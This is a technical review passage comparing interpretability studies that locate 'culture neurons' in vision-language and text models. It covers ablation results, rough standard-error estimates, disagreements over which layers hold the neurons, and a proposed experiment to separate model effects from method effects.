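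They measured two effects. The accuracy change is the masked model's accuracy minus the full model's, in percentage points. The flip rate is the percentage of questions on which the two models give different answers. Suppose a mask changes 12 answers out of 100: seven from right to wrong, two from wrong to right, and three from one wrong option to another. The flip rate is then 12%, and accuracy falls by five points.

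A drop in accuracy on Irish questions after removing the "Ireland neurons" isn't enough to show that these neurons are specific to Ireland, because removing them might hurt all answers equally. The self-cross gap corrects for this. Let $\Delta(s,e)$ be the accuracy change on questions about culture $e$ when the mask comes from culture $s$. With 25 cultures, the gap is

$$G = \frac{1}{25}\sum_{e}\Big[\Delta(e,e) - \frac{1}{24}\sum_{s \neq e}\Delta(s,e)\Big]$$

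A large negative value means that masking a culture's neurons mostly damages answers about that culture. When the same subtraction is applied to flip rates, a large positive value means this instead.

Every culture has equal weight in the average, so the pooled groups for India, Indonesia and the Spanish-speaking countries make up only 12% of the result, although they contain 44% of the evaluation questions. Zhao and colleagues also looked at finer groupings of the Indian and Spanish-speaking pairs, but only in Qwen2.5-VL and only with ConAct, so these don't help compare models.

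### Results

The table gives the average effects on questions about the mask's own culture and about other cultures. The random mask isn't tied to any culture, so it has only one value for each measure.

| Model | Selector | Accuracy, own culture | Accuracy, other cultures | Gap | Flip rate, own culture | Flip rate, other cultures | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | Random | −0.19 | | | 4.66 | | |
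| | LAP | +0.96 | +1.07 | −0.08 | 17.05 | 17.21 | −0.16 |
| | LAPE | +0.56 | +0.61 | −0.05 | 4.64 | 4.12 | +0.52 |
| | MAD | −4.64 | −1.31 | −3.33 | 12.03 | 5.96 | +6.07 |
| | ConAct | −5.52 | −0.64 | −4.88 | 12.61 | 4.25 | +8.36 |
| Pangea | Random | 1.02 | | | 6.45 | | |
| | LAP | +1.00 | +0.89 | +0.11 | 24.10 | 23.82 | +0.28 |
| | LAPE | −0.74 | −0.37 | −0.38 | 6.52 | 6.18 | +0.34 |
| | MAD | −4.20 | −1.34 | −2.86 | 13.55 | 8.80 | +4.75 |
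| | ConAct | −4.33 | −0.72 | −3.61 | 12.99 | 7.34 | +5.65 |
| LLaVA | Random | −0.50 | | | 7.01 | | |
| | LAP | −2.50 | −2.74 | +0.24 | 17.82 | 17.74 | +0.08 |
| | LAPE | −4.43 | −4.44 | +0.01 | 11.44 | 11.28 | +0.15 |
| | MAD | −1.46 | −0.53 | −0.93 | 7.74 | 6.56 | +1.18 |
| | ConAct | −1.39 | −0.63 | −0.76 | 9.58 | 7.63 | +1.95 |

Switching off the neurons that ConAct selected for a culture had the most selective effect in Qwen2.5-VL. It changed 12.61% of answers about that culture but only 4.25% of answers about other cultures, slightly fewer than switching off the same number of random neurons did. Pangea showed the same pattern, but less strongly.

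In LLaVA, masking the neurons picked by LAPE, the entropy selector, lowered accuracy the most (4.43 points). But it lowered accuracy on other cultures just as much (4.44 points), so LAPE had picked neurons that LLaVA needs for these questions in general. In Qwen2.5-VL and Pangea, the LAPE masks changed hardly more answers than the random mask, so the neurons LAPE picked there mattered little.

LAP ranks neurons by how often they fire. Masking the neurons it selected changed 17–24% of answers, but accuracy rose by about one point in the two models with a Qwen backbone, because slightly more answers became correct than became wrong. Zhao and colleagues suggest that some of these neurons carry misleading cues, and that removing them therefore works like pruning.

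The random baseline is a single draw of 1% of the neurons, so it doesn't show how much the result would vary between draws. Its neurons are also spread over all layers, unlike those ConAct selects. Zhao and colleagues also tried a random mask that matched ConAct's number of neurons in each layer and report comparable results, so the choice of layers alone is unlikely to explain the damage.

It isn't clear which definition of the MAD score produced the MAD results. The 2025 preprint defines the score by the strength of a neuron's positive activations, while the version published in March 2026 defines it by how often the neuron fires, yet both versions report identical results. The comparison between models relies mainly on ConAct, whose definition didn't change.

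### How much could be chance?

Zhao and colleagues' results table has no error bars, but the flip rates and question counts allow a rough calculation. For each question, the change in correctness is −1, 0 or +1. It can be nonzero only if the answer changed. If $f$ is the flip rate and $\Delta$ the accuracy change, both as fractions, the variance of the change is therefore at most $f - \Delta^2$. The standard error of the average over 25 cultures, with $N_c$ evaluation questions about culture $c$, is then at most about

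$$\mathrm{SE} \approx \frac{1}{25}\sqrt{(f-\Delta^2)\sum_c \frac{1}{N_c}}$$

The sum is about 0.178. For ConAct in LLaVA, $f$ is 0.0958 and $\Delta$ is −0.0139, which gives a standard error of about 0.5 percentage points. For Qwen2.5-VL and Pangea, the standard error is about 0.6 points. These estimates cover only the effect of a mask on its own culture. The effect on other cultures is an average over 24 masks, so it should add little error.

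The standard errors could be larger because answers to questions about the same image may not be independent. If a mask makes the model misread an image, the model may get both questions about it wrong. In the worst case, each pair of questions provides no more information than a single question, and the standard errors grow by a factor of about 1.4, to between 0.7 and 0.9 points. The standard error of the average is therefore between half a point and one point.

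LLaVA's gap of −0.76 is at most one and a half standard errors from zero. Two standard errors either side of it, using the smaller error, is a range of about −1.8 to +0.3. The gaps in Qwen2.5-VL and Pangea are at least four standard errors from zero with the larger error. The difference between Pangea and LLaVA is roughly two and a half to three and a half standard errors, so it is unlikely to be chance.

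The results for single cultures are much less certain. For a culture with 100 questions, the standard error at Qwen2.5-VL's flip rate is about 3.5 points, so a drop of five points, or five answers, would not be surprising even if a mask had no real effect. The biggest ConAct drops that the preprint mentions for Pangea were 11.3 points for Romania (17 of 151 answers) and 8.6 points for Ireland (14 of 163). Chance probably exaggerates these drops, as it tends to exaggerate the largest of many noisy results.

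Apparent links between particular cultures could also arise by chance. Zhao and colleagues note that switching off Qwen2.5-VL's neurons for Egypt had a noticeable effect on questions from the Ethiopia-Oromo group, and point out that both are African. But each model has 600 combinations of one culture's mask with another culture's questions. With about 100 questions per culture and the flip rate that ConAct masks typically have on other cultures, one or two of these would show a change of six points or more by chance.

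LLaVA's flip rates give a clearer result than its accuracy. The ConAct masks changed 9.58% of answers about the culture they target and 7.63% of answers about other cultures. This 1.95-point gap is about three to four standard errors from zero, so the masks seem somewhat selective in LLaVA. But ConAct picks neurons that fire more often for one culture, so switching them off removes more activity on that culture's questions, which could change more answers whether or not the neurons carry useful knowledge.

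### What the three models have in common

Pangea's results resemble Qwen2.5-VL's, and the most obvious explanation is that both are built on Qwen language models. Pangea uses Qwen2, the direct predecessor of the Qwen2.5 model in Qwen2.5-VL, and both decoders have 28 layers. This doesn't establish that Qwen2.5's weights started from Qwen2's.

Their later training was very different. According to the *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba's Qwen team trained a vision encoder from scratch and trained the model on about 4.1 trillion tokens, including documents, videos and pictures of landmarks and celebrities. In *Pangea*, Yue, Song and colleagues (2024) used an existing vision encoder, CLIP. They first trained only the connector, on 558,000 examples, and then the whole model, on six million instructions in 39 languages, of which 1.5 million concerned culturally specific images. Pangea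 then averaged 54.3 on multilingual text tests, compared with 54.5 for its backbone. Since it kept most of the backbone's language abilities, it could plausibly have kept cultural neurons too.

Pangea is also related to LLaVA. Yue and colleagues used the design of LLaVA-NeXT, the generation that includes LLaVA-v1.6. They also used the same CLIP encoder that the LLaVA-NeXT team uses in its baseline experiments (LLaVA, 2024).

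| Pair | In common | Different |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL and Pangea | Qwen lineage, 28 decoder layers | Vision encoder, connector, later training data |
| Pangea and LLaVA | LLaVA design, CLIP vision encoder | Backbone, number of decoder layers, instruction data and its range of languages |
| Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA | Approximate size, general plan of encoder, connector and decoder | Backbone, vision encoder, connector, training data |

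Pangea combines LLaVA's design with a Qwen backbone, which helps separate the effects of the two. Its ablation results are close to Qwen2.5-VL's and far from LLaVA's, which suggests that the backbone matters more than the design. Consistent with this, the distribution of selected neurons across Pangea's layers is very similar to Qwen2.5-VL's, and strongly varying firing probabilities are common in both models but almost absent in LLaVA. However, these varying probabilities probably come mostly from rarely firing neurons, so they are more likely to reflect a general trait of the backbones than how the models handle culture.

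Training data is a competing explanation. Pangea's developers chose training data from many cultures, and Qwen2.5-VL was trained on a very large multilingual dataset. If broad data creates culture-sensitive neurons, these two models would have them and LLaVA might not, regardless of their backbones.

A cleaner comparison would use models with different backbones and the same later training. Such models may already exist. In a separate post, LLaVA (2024) reports applying one training recipe to several backbones of similar size, including Mistral and Qwen. If the Qwen version had a large self-cross gap and the Mistral version did not, the difference would come from the backbone. If both gaps were small, that would suggest the later training was responsible instead.

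### Where the selected neurons are

Zhao and colleagues contradict themselves about which layers contain the neurons. In their introduction, they report concentrations in mid-to-late layers. In their results, they describe clusters in the first layer and in layers 6–8 of Qwen2.5-VL, and they conclude that the neurons cluster in early to middle layers. The results section is more reliable because it describes the actual counts. In the abstract of the published version, they say only that the neurons cluster in specific layers, which vary by model.

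The layers where culture-sensitive neurons appear also depend on the selector. In Qwen2.5-VL, the neurons ConAct selects are spread more evenly over the middle and late layers than those from other selectors, while MAD mostly skips layers 15–18, at a relative depth of roughly 0.55 to 0.65. In LLaVA's 32-layer decoder, the neurons MAD selects are concentrated in layers 15–24, at a relative depth of about 0.5 to 0.75. MAD therefore finds many neurons in LLaVA at about the depth where it finds few in Qwen2.5-VL. ConAct, by contrast, selects more of its LLaVA neurons from layers 0–6.

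The layers also vary by culture. In Qwen2.5-VL, a higher proportion of the neurons ConAct selects for Bulgaria and Indonesia are in layers 6–8 than of those it selects for other cultures. In Pangea, the neurons for the pooled Spanish-speaking group are concentrated in layers 0–5. This may be partly due to the pooling, which gives the group about ten times as many questions as Nigeria or Russia and makes its firing probabilities less noisy.

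These figures show where the selected neurons are, but only some of those neurons may cause the drop in accuracy. A mask in Qwen2.5-VL contains about 5,300 neurons, and a few hundred in one part of the decoder could cause the whole drop. Researchers could check this by switching the neurons back on one layer at a time and measuring how much accuracy recovers.

### Why the effect is so small in LLaVA

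LLaVA probably has culture-sensitive neurons in the weak sense that some of its neurons respond differently to different cultures. On average, firing probabilities vary more across cultures in LLaVA than in the other two models, though some of that variation will be noise or differences in topic. It is still unclear whether LLaVA depends on any such neurons for its answers.

LLaVA may also have less cultural knowledge to lose, but its low accuracy alone doesn't explain its result. With no neurons switched off, the models correctly answered an average of 57% (Qwen2.5-VL), 49% (Pangea) and 47% (LLaVA) of the evaluation questions across the 25 cultures. Guessing would give 25%. Pangea's accuracy is barely higher than LLaVA's, but the ConAct gap is about 15% of the accuracy above chance in both Pangea and Qwen2.5-VL, and only 3% in LLaVA.

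But accuracy above chance doesn't come only from cultural knowledge. Romero and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5-7B, an earlier model with a different backbone, dropped from 49.6% to 30% on CVQA without the answer options. Much of its success apparently came from comparing the options. If LLaVA-v1.6 works the same way, it would lose few correct answers without its cultural knowledge. Pangea might do better without the options because of its cultural training, but nobody has tested the two models this way.

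Another possibility is that LLaVA has neurons that matter for particular cultures, but the selectors miss them. Zhao and colleagues designed ConAct in response to firing patterns in Qwen2.5-VL and Pangea, and expected it to help most in those models. All the selectors here rely on counts of positive firings, so the gradient-based selector of Yamamoto and colleagues might find different neurons in LLaVA.

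Zhao and colleagues favor a third possibility, that cultural knowledge in LLaVA is more diffuse. If ten thousand neurons each contribute a little to the model's knowledge of Ireland, removing a few thousand of them may not change many answers. The layer counts offer weak support for this. The researchers had predicted that ConAct and MAD would pick similar neurons in LLaVA, but the two selectors concentrate on different layers and still produce similarly small gaps. If the knowledge were in one compact group of neurons, you might expect one of the selectors to find it, though both could have missed it.

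The knowledge might even be outside the part of the model that Zhao and colleagues searched. *When East Asia Loses Its Names* examines how vision-language models describe Chinese, Japanese and Korean artifacts. When a model attributed an artifact to a specific neighboring country, the paper linked the mistake to errors in the vision encoder or in the early combination of image and text. It more often linked vaguer labels, such as "Asian", to later layers of the language model. Some cultural recognition therefore seems to happen before the language model does much processing. But this doesn't explain why LLaVA differs from Pangea, because both use a CLIP encoder, although Pangea's developers trained theirs further on culturally diverse images.

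It's unclear which explanation is right, but the selector seems the most likely weak point, since LAPE also behaved differently in LLaVA than in the other two models. Zhao and colleagues used 1% masks throughout, and varying the size would help distinguish the explanations. If a better selector produced a large gap in LLaVA with a 1% mask, the existing selectors were the problem. If no selector produced a large gap at 1% but the gap grew steadily at 2%, 5% and 10%, the knowledge is probably spread across many neurons. If the gap stayed near zero at every size while accuracy fell equally for all cultures, LLaVA's answers about a given culture probably don't depend on a separate set of decoder neurons.

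## Two studies of text models that disagree about where culture neurons are

The vision-language results left open whether LLaVA differs from the other models or whether the selectors work badly in it. Research on text models raises a similar doubt. Two teams each found the same pattern in every model they tested, but one located culture neurons mainly in the upper layers, near the output, and the other in shallow to middle layers. Both teams studied versions of Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B, so a difference between models can't explain the disagreement.

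### Upper layers: selecting by how neurons fire

For *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models*, Namazifard and Galke built MUREL, a collection of 85.2 million tokens of text from 69 existing datasets. It covers six cultures, each identified with a language: English, German, Danish, Chinese, Russian and Persian. The texts include proverbs, idioms, poetry, slang and descriptions of social norms. Some are survey items rewritten as statements, such as the German for "Family is important in my life".

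They used CAPE, the entropy score based on firing probabilities, to find culture neurons in the base versions of Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B, with 10 million tokens per culture. They then removed language neurons, which they had found with 100 million tokens of Wikipedia per language. In all four models, the culture neurons were mostly in the upper layers, although Llama-2, which was trained mainly on English, had a second peak in the bottom layers. An average of 56.7% of a culture's neurons remained after the language neurons were removed, and they call these remaining neurons "pure".

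The Qwen result may cover only part of the model. Namazifard and Galke meant to select 1% of each model's MLP neurons, but the 1,004 they report for Qwen2.5-7B are only 0.19% of its 530,432. Their appendix gives the total as 100,352, which is 28 layers times 3,584. But 3,584 is the length of the model's residual-stream vector, and each MLP block has 18,944 neurons. One percent of 100,352 is 1,004, so the wrong total fully explains the shortfall without an activity cutoff. If they only miscounted, their selection was stricter than intended. If they recorded only 3,584 neurons per layer, they never examined 81% of Qwen's MLP neurons.

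They also found no pure culture neuron shared by all six cultures, and concluded that cultural representations are highly specific. But their selector almost guarantees this result. A neuron counts for a culture only if its firing probability exceeds a cutoff. Suppose the cutoff is 0.5, close to the values that other researchers report for Llama models. A neuron that passes for all six cultures has six probabilities between 0.5 and 1. Its entropy is lowest when two of them are 1 and four are 0.5, which normalize to 0.25 and 0.125:

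$$-(2 \times 0.25 \ln 0.25 + 4 \times 0.125 \ln 0.125) \approx 0.693 + 1.040 = 1.733$$

That is 97% of the maximum, $\ln 6 \approx 1.792$. CAPE keeps only the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy, so it would almost certainly reject any neuron that often fires for every culture.

To test whether the models depend on the selected neurons, Namazifard and Galke set them to zero and measured perplexity, as Tang and colleagues had done for language neurons. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text of $T$ tokens:

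$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} \ln P(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})\Big)$$

A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing a culture's neurons raised perplexity most on that culture's held-out texts and had little effect on other cultures' texts. Removing only the pure neurons produced about 76% of the increase. Removing the same number of random neurons changed almost nothing. The other three models behaved similarly.

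These results show that the neurons matter for predicting the texts, but not that they hold cultural knowledge. Each culture's texts are in its own language, and the mix of genres can differ too, since the sources include German fairy tales and classical Chinese poems. A mask that makes the model worse at Chinese, or at poetry, will raise perplexity on the Chinese texts even if it removes no knowledge about China. Subtracting language neurons reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Measuring the effect of the same mask on Chinese Wikipedia articles about chemistry would show how much of the increase comes from language.

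### Shallow to middle layers: selecting by effect on answers

Yamamoto and colleagues studied six instruction-tuned models from five developers. They chose neurons with their gradient-based selector and filters, using BLEnD questions about food, work life and sport, then tested those neurons on questions about education, family, and holidays and leisure. To find what they call culture-general neurons, they pooled the questions from all 16 countries and regions, took the top 1% of MLP neurons and the top 0.2% of attention neurons, and then applied the filters.

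They masked these neurons and compared the result with those from ten random masks of the same size. The table gives accuracy in percent. CommonsenseQA tests everyday reasoning that mostly doesn't require knowledge of a particular culture.

| Model | BLEnD: before | After | Change | Random masks | CommonsenseQA: before | After | Change | Random masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 64.2 | 37.9 | −26.3 | 63.6 | 79.7 | 75.1 | −4.6 | 79.2 |
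| Gemma-3-27B | 61.4 | 40.0 | −21.4 | 62.2 | 80.9 | 79.3 | −1.6 | 78.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 66.0 | 35.8 | −30.1 | 65.5 | 81.8 | 75.2 | −6.5 | 80.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.2 | 32.2 | −28.0 | 57.8 | 76.7 | 52.0 | −24.8 | 72.8 |
| phi-4 | 63.9 | 35.1 | −28.8 | 63.3 | 80.4 | 70.6 | −9.8 | 78.9 |
| Falcon3-10B | 58.0 | 35.5 | −22.5 | 57.6 | 79.7 | 71.9 | −7.9 | 78.9 |

BLEnD accuracy fell by 21 to 30 points in every model, far more than with random masks. This is strong evidence that all six models depend on a small set of neurons to answer BLEnD questions. But the neurons are much less specific to culture in Llama-3.1-8B than in the other models. Llama lost 80% of its above-chance accuracy on BLEnD (where chance is 25%) and 44% on CommonsenseQA (where chance is 20%). The other five models lost 59–74% on BLEnD and 3–16% on CommonsenseQA.

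Yamamoto and colleagues point out that CommonsenseQA has some cultural questions, including one about an island country where ferrets are popular. That could explain the moderate drops, but not Llama's much larger one, since all the models answered the same questions. Llama could still answer multiple-choice questions, as it scored 96% on the control questions about country names. It may be more fragile than the other models. On QNLI, a test of whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, random masks alone lowered Llama's score by about nine points. The culture mask lowered it from 64% to 49%, roughly the level of guessing.

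A single random mask can be a misleading baseline because the effects of random masks vary widely. Gemma-3-27B's accuracy on CommonsenseQA had a standard deviation of 6.7 points across the ten random masks, so some of them must have lowered it substantially. On CulturalBench, another test of cultural knowledge, the culture mask lowered the same model's accuracy from 81% to 70%, but this drop wasn't statistically significant because results varied so much across the random masks.

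Results on cultural values are less consistent than those on knowledge. In WorldValuesBench, a model predicts how people in a country answered survey questions. The culture mask significantly lowered the scores of three models (Gemma-3-12B, Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B), but the scores of phi-4 and Falcon3-10B rose slightly.

The study contradicts Namazifard and Galke on the depth of the neurons. In all six models, the culture-general neurons were mostly in the MLP blocks of shallow to middle layers. In Gemma-3-12B, which has 48 layers, 48% of these neurons were in seven MLP blocks (layer 7 and layers 9–14), about 15% to 30% of the way through the model.

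### Neurons for single countries

Yamamoto and colleagues also selected neurons for each of eight countries, removed each set in turn, and ranked the 16 countries and regions in BLEnD by how much accuracy they lost, with rank 1 for the largest loss. Averaged over the six models, the country whose neurons were removed always ranked closest to 1, with averages from 1.00 for China and South Korea to 3.50 for Iran. There were exceptions within single models. For example, removing Llama-3.1-8B's neurons for Indonesia lowered accuracy for every country.

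The masks also lowered accuracy for other countries. Removing the neurons for Mexico affected Spain most after Mexico itself, with an average rank of 3.83. Yamamoto and colleagues conclude that historically or geographically related cultures share neurons. But some countries lose accuracy easily whatever the mask. Spain and Indonesia rank high under most masks, and Ethiopia ranks low under all of them. To correct for this, you can compare a country's rank under one mask with its average rank under the masks for other countries.

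| Neurons removed | Questions about | Average rank | Average rank under the other masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | West Java | 2.0 | 8.5 |
| South Korea | North Korea | 6.5 | 11.7 |
| Iran | Azerbaijan | 4.8 | 8.4 |
| Mexico | Spain | 3.8 | 6.1 |
| China | Spain | 3.7 | 6.1 |

If the ranks were random, an average over six models would have a standard deviation of about 1.9. The links between Indonesia and its province West Java, and between the two Koreas, are therefore fairly convincing. The effect of Mexico's neurons on Spain is unconvincing because it is only slightly larger than chance variation, and China's neurons affect Spain just as much.

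### Both methods in the same model

The two studies differ in almost every part of their design.

| | Namazifard and Galke | Yamamoto and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Texts in each culture's own language | Multiple-choice questions in English |
| Basis of selection | Share of tokens on which a neuron fires | Estimated effect on the answer at the neuron's highest-scoring token |
| Models | Four base models | Six instruction-tuned models |
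| Test | Perplexity | Accuracy |
| Location | Upper layers | Shallow to middle layers |
| Neurons that serve many cultures | None shared by all six | Thousands in each model |

Instruction tuning is unlikely to explain why the two studies found the neurons in different layers. In an appendix experiment, Yamamoto and colleagues ran the published CAPE code on the same instruction-tuned Gemma-3-12B that they had studied with their own selector. CAPE located the neurons for Chinese culture mainly in deep layers, while their selector located them in shallow to middle layers. Since the model was the same, the difference in location came from the method.

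They could not reproduce CAPE's main effect, however. Masking a culture's full set of CAPE neurons raised perplexity most on that culture's texts, as in the original study, but masking only the pure neurons had little impact. Many of the pure sets were also small. Subtracting the language neurons left only 60 of 412 Danish neurons and 80 of 477 German ones, compared with 2,462 of 3,897 Chinese ones. On average across the six cultures, 37% of the neurons were pure, well below the original study's 56.7%, although that figure covers four models. Yamamoto and colleagues suspect that most of the neurons CAPE selects are really language neurons. They also note that they used a different version of Gemma and may have used different settings, such as input length.

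None of the CAPE sets noticeably changed accuracy on BLEnD, CulturalBench or the etiquette test NormAd. Yamamoto and colleagues propose that the upper-layer neurons respond to token patterns typical of a culture's texts. They cite research suggesting that multilingual models convert text into a shared representation in the early layers, process its meaning in the middle layers and convert the result back into a particular language in the upper layers. Upper-layer neurons might therefore help a model write Persian without helping it answer questions about Iran.

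But all the questions in this test were in English. In *Disentangling Language and Culture for Evaluating Multilingual Large Language Models*, Ying, Tang and colleagues (2025) found that models do better on cultural questions when the language matches the culture. If Persian prompts give a model access to knowledge that English prompts don't, English questions could miss the neurons involved. BLEnD also has short-answer questions in local languages. When Yamamoto and colleagues masked the neurons chosen by their own selector, accuracy on these questions fell by 5–12 points in five models and by 23 in Llama-3.1-8B. They didn't report the same test for the CAPE neurons.

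The two tests also favor different kinds of neurons. If 2% of the tokens in a text depend on cultural knowledge, and a mask cuts the probability of each to a tenth of its former value, the average loss rises by $0.02 \times \ln 10 \approx 0.046$ and perplexity rises by less than 5%. A second mask that leaves the knowledge intact but makes every token 10% less likely raises perplexity by 11%. The second mask would look more important in a perplexity test, even though the first could ruin the model's answers on BLEnD and the second might not change any.

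### Which part of the method matters

A comparison in Yamamoto and colleagues' study suggests that how a neuron's scores are combined across tokens affects where culture neurons are found. Using the same model and questions, they averaged each neuron's scores over all tokens instead of taking the highest. The neurons selected this way had little effect on accuracy, and most were in very shallow and very deep MLP layers. CAPE also averages over tokens, so this choice may explain much of the disagreement.

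The selected neurons also depend on the questions used, even when the selector stays the same. In Gemma-3-12B, selecting with NormAd instead of BLEnD gave a set of about 8,000 neurons that shared only 1,347 with the BLEnD set. Chance would produce an overlap of a hundred or fewer, but five-sixths of each set still differed. Removing the NormAd set lowered BLEnD accuracy by 17 points, compared with 26 for the BLEnD set. Several different lists of neurons from one model can therefore qualify as its culture neurons, so treating any one list as complete is risky.

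Selecting neurons with gradients doesn't always favor shallow layers. *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (Gamboa, Feng and Lee, 2026) compared firing entropy with integrated gradients, which add up a neuron's estimated effect as its activation rises in small steps from zero to its actual value. The paper studied social stereotypes, not cultural knowledge, in three models, including the same instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B. The neurons selected with gradients were mostly in the top layers, and in Llama especially in the last two. They were scored by their effect on the model's choice between two words to fill a blank, such as "Women" and "Men". In BLEnD, the model answers with a letter instead. That difference may explain why more of the selected neurons were in late layers, but the subject and the scoring formula also differed.

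Gamboa and colleagues' results do support two of Yamamoto and colleagues' findings. First, the neurons selected by entropy again mattered less to the answers than those selected by gradients. Removing the entropy-selected neurons reduced a measure of bias by 1–20%, compared with 22–85% for the gradient-selected ones. Second, Llama was again the most fragile model. Removing the gradient-selected neurons lowered its accuracy on general tests by 10 points, compared with 4.4 points for Gemma-3-4B and 1.5 for Olmo-3-7B.

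*Language Arithmetics* (2025) used firing entropy to look for language neurons in several models, including Llama-3.1-8B, and also found them in deeper layers. This fits the suspicion that the location of CAPE's neurons reflects language, but we would expect the same result if firing entropy favored deep layers regardless of the texts' content.

Namazifard and Galke don't seem to have replied to the failed reproduction. The December 2025 version of *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* still places the neurons mainly in upper layers, but says the neurons can be changed "largely independently" of language neurons, where an earlier version said "independently".

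Later work hasn't settled the disagreement, partly because it measures other things. Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026) cite both studies in *The Culture Within* and examine the same two models. They gave the models false statements about a country's customs, for instance that Indonesians open gifts immediately, and blocked the flow of information from those statements. Most of the effect on the answers passed through layers 12–15 of Llama's 32 and layers 18–23 of Gemma's 48, a relative depth of about 0.38 to 0.48 in both.

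*Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded* (2026) instead copied a layer's activations from a prompt about one culture into a prompt about another and checked whether the model then preferred a name from the first culture. Across 18 models, this worked best in the last quarter of the layers, at a median relative depth of 0.89.

Each of these methods gives similar depths in different models, but the depths differ from one method to another. Each method may be correctly locating a different step. A model could retrieve information about a country in its early to middle layers, process a custom stated in the prompt around the middle, and select a name near the end. Agreement across models would then be evidence about how models work, but only about the step that the method picks out. Agreement could also come entirely from the method, if the scoring rule favored certain layers regardless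 of what the model had learned. Testing more models with the same method can't distinguish these possibilities.

### An experiment to separate model from method

A direct test would vary the model, the selector and the dataset separately. Researchers could apply both selectors to the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B, using both MUREL and BLEnD, which would give eight sets of neurons for each culture. Much of MUREL, such as the poems and proverbs, has no set answer for the gradient method to score, but the method could use the probability of the next token there instead. The comparison would have to use cultures found in both datasets, mainly China, Iran and the English-speaking countries.

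If CAPE chose upper layers and the gradient method chose shallow ones on both datasets, the disagreement would come from the selection methods. If both methods chose upper layers on MUREL and shallow ones on BLEnD, it would come from the datasets. In that case, running CAPE on Chinese and English versions of the same BLEnD questions would show whether the language of the text made the difference.

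Every set would need the same tests: accuracy on cultural questions in English and in the local language, and perplexity on cultural and ordinary texts in that language. The random masks should match each set layer by layer. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026), a study of neurons on which a model's general performance depends, did something similar by replacing each neuron with a random one from the same part of the same layer.

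The results could then be compared using a single measure. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) recorded how much removing the neurons for each task hurt every other task, and compared the resulting tables across six models. The average rank correlation (Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated) was 0.59. A table for culture would have a row for each set of neurons removed and a column for each country tested. Each country's average loss should be subtracted first, or the models would seem to agree just because questions about Spain are easily disrupted and questions about Ethiopia are not.

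Suppose the correlation between Gemma and Llama is 0.6 with the same selector, but the correlation between the two selectors within Gemma is only 0.1. The agreement between models would then depend on the selector, and finding it again in a third model would add little evidence. If both correlations were around 0.6, the models would share a pattern that doesn't depend on the selector.

The most informative outcome might be for the two sets of neurons to affect different tests. Removing the shallow neurons might lower accuracy in every language but barely raise perplexity, while removing the upper ones might raise perplexity only on texts in the matching language. Both teams would then have found neurons with real effects, but only the shallow ones would be good candidates for cultural knowledge.

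## Layers, information routes and sparse features compared across model families

Neurons may be too small a unit for finding what models have in common. Two models could process a question about Ethiopia in the same order and at similar depths but divide the processing among their neurons quite differently. Several studies have compared whole layers, the routes by which information travels between tokens, and sparse features across model families. The models are more alike in the order and rough depth of processing than in how many units are involved. But some of the similarity would probably appear for any subject, not just culture, and none of these studies tests whether the sparse features in one model correspond to those in another.

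The studies rely on four tools. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a label, such as a culture, from a layer's activations. It can show that a layer contains the information, but not that the model uses it. The logit lens applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer to see which word the model would produce if it stopped there. Activation patching copies activations from one run of the model into another and checks whether the answer changes. Attention knockout stops some tokens from attending to certain earlier ones, which cuts a route between them but leaves the rest of the model unchanged.

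### Recognizing a name and producing it

*Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded* tested 18 models from eight families on 270 mythological figures, one for each of 27 roles in ten traditions. Death personified, for example, is Thanatos in Greek mythology, Kalma in Finnish and Yama in Indian. The probes had to identify the tradition from a model's activations as it read a sentence like "Kalma embodies the role of death personified". In a separate test, the model was given the tradition and the role and had to name the figure.

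At their best layer, the probes were right 61–88% of the time, while the models gave the right name only 9–43% of the time. Chance for the probes is 10%, but a better baseline is a classifier that uses only the letter combinations in the name, because spelling can indicate a name's origin, as with the Finnish "Väinämöinen". That classifier was right 60% of the time. The probes did significantly better than the classifier in 17 models, but not in Gemma-4-E2B, the smallest Gemma tested.

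The paper concludes that models represent the culture but lose it when they produce an answer. In every model, the most common outcome was that the probe identified the tradition but the model failed to give the name. But the two tests differ, because the probe's sentence already contains the name, and recognizing Kalma as Finnish is easier than coming up with "Kalma".

A multiple-choice control reduces the difference between the tests. The model had to pick the right name from the ten that fill the same role in the ten traditions, so chance was again about 10%. Average accuracy was 67%, compared with 26% when the model had to produce the name itself. The paper attributes the remaining gap to a failure during generation, but multiple choice also shows the model the right name, so much of the gap could be the ordinary difference between recognition and recall. When a model got all five phrasings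 of a question wrong, its five answers began with the same word only 1.1% of the time, which looks more like guessing than like a famous name replacing the right one.

| Model | Probe | Multiple choice | Producing the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.25 |
| Phi-4 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.31 |
| Yi-1.5-34B | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.26 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.32 |
| Qwen-3.6-27B | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.35 |
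| Gemma-4-31B | 0.69 | 0.95 | 0.43 |

All 18 models share the gap between probe and output scores, but probe scores don't reliably show how families differ. Gemma-4-31B has one of the lowest probe scores and the highest output score. It also picks the right name in 95% of multiple-choice questions, so it clearly encodes more than a linear probe can detect. Across all the models, probe and output scores are almost unrelated (a correlation of about −0.17, calculated from the published figures). A low probe score may only mean that a model stores the information in a form that a linear classifier detects poorly.

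### How late do names become readable?

With the logit lens, the correct names became readable only near the final layers of every model, at relative depths of 0.88–0.97. Names counted as readable when the first token of the correct name was the top prediction for at least 5% of the 270 figures (about 14). Most models did not reach 25% at any depth.

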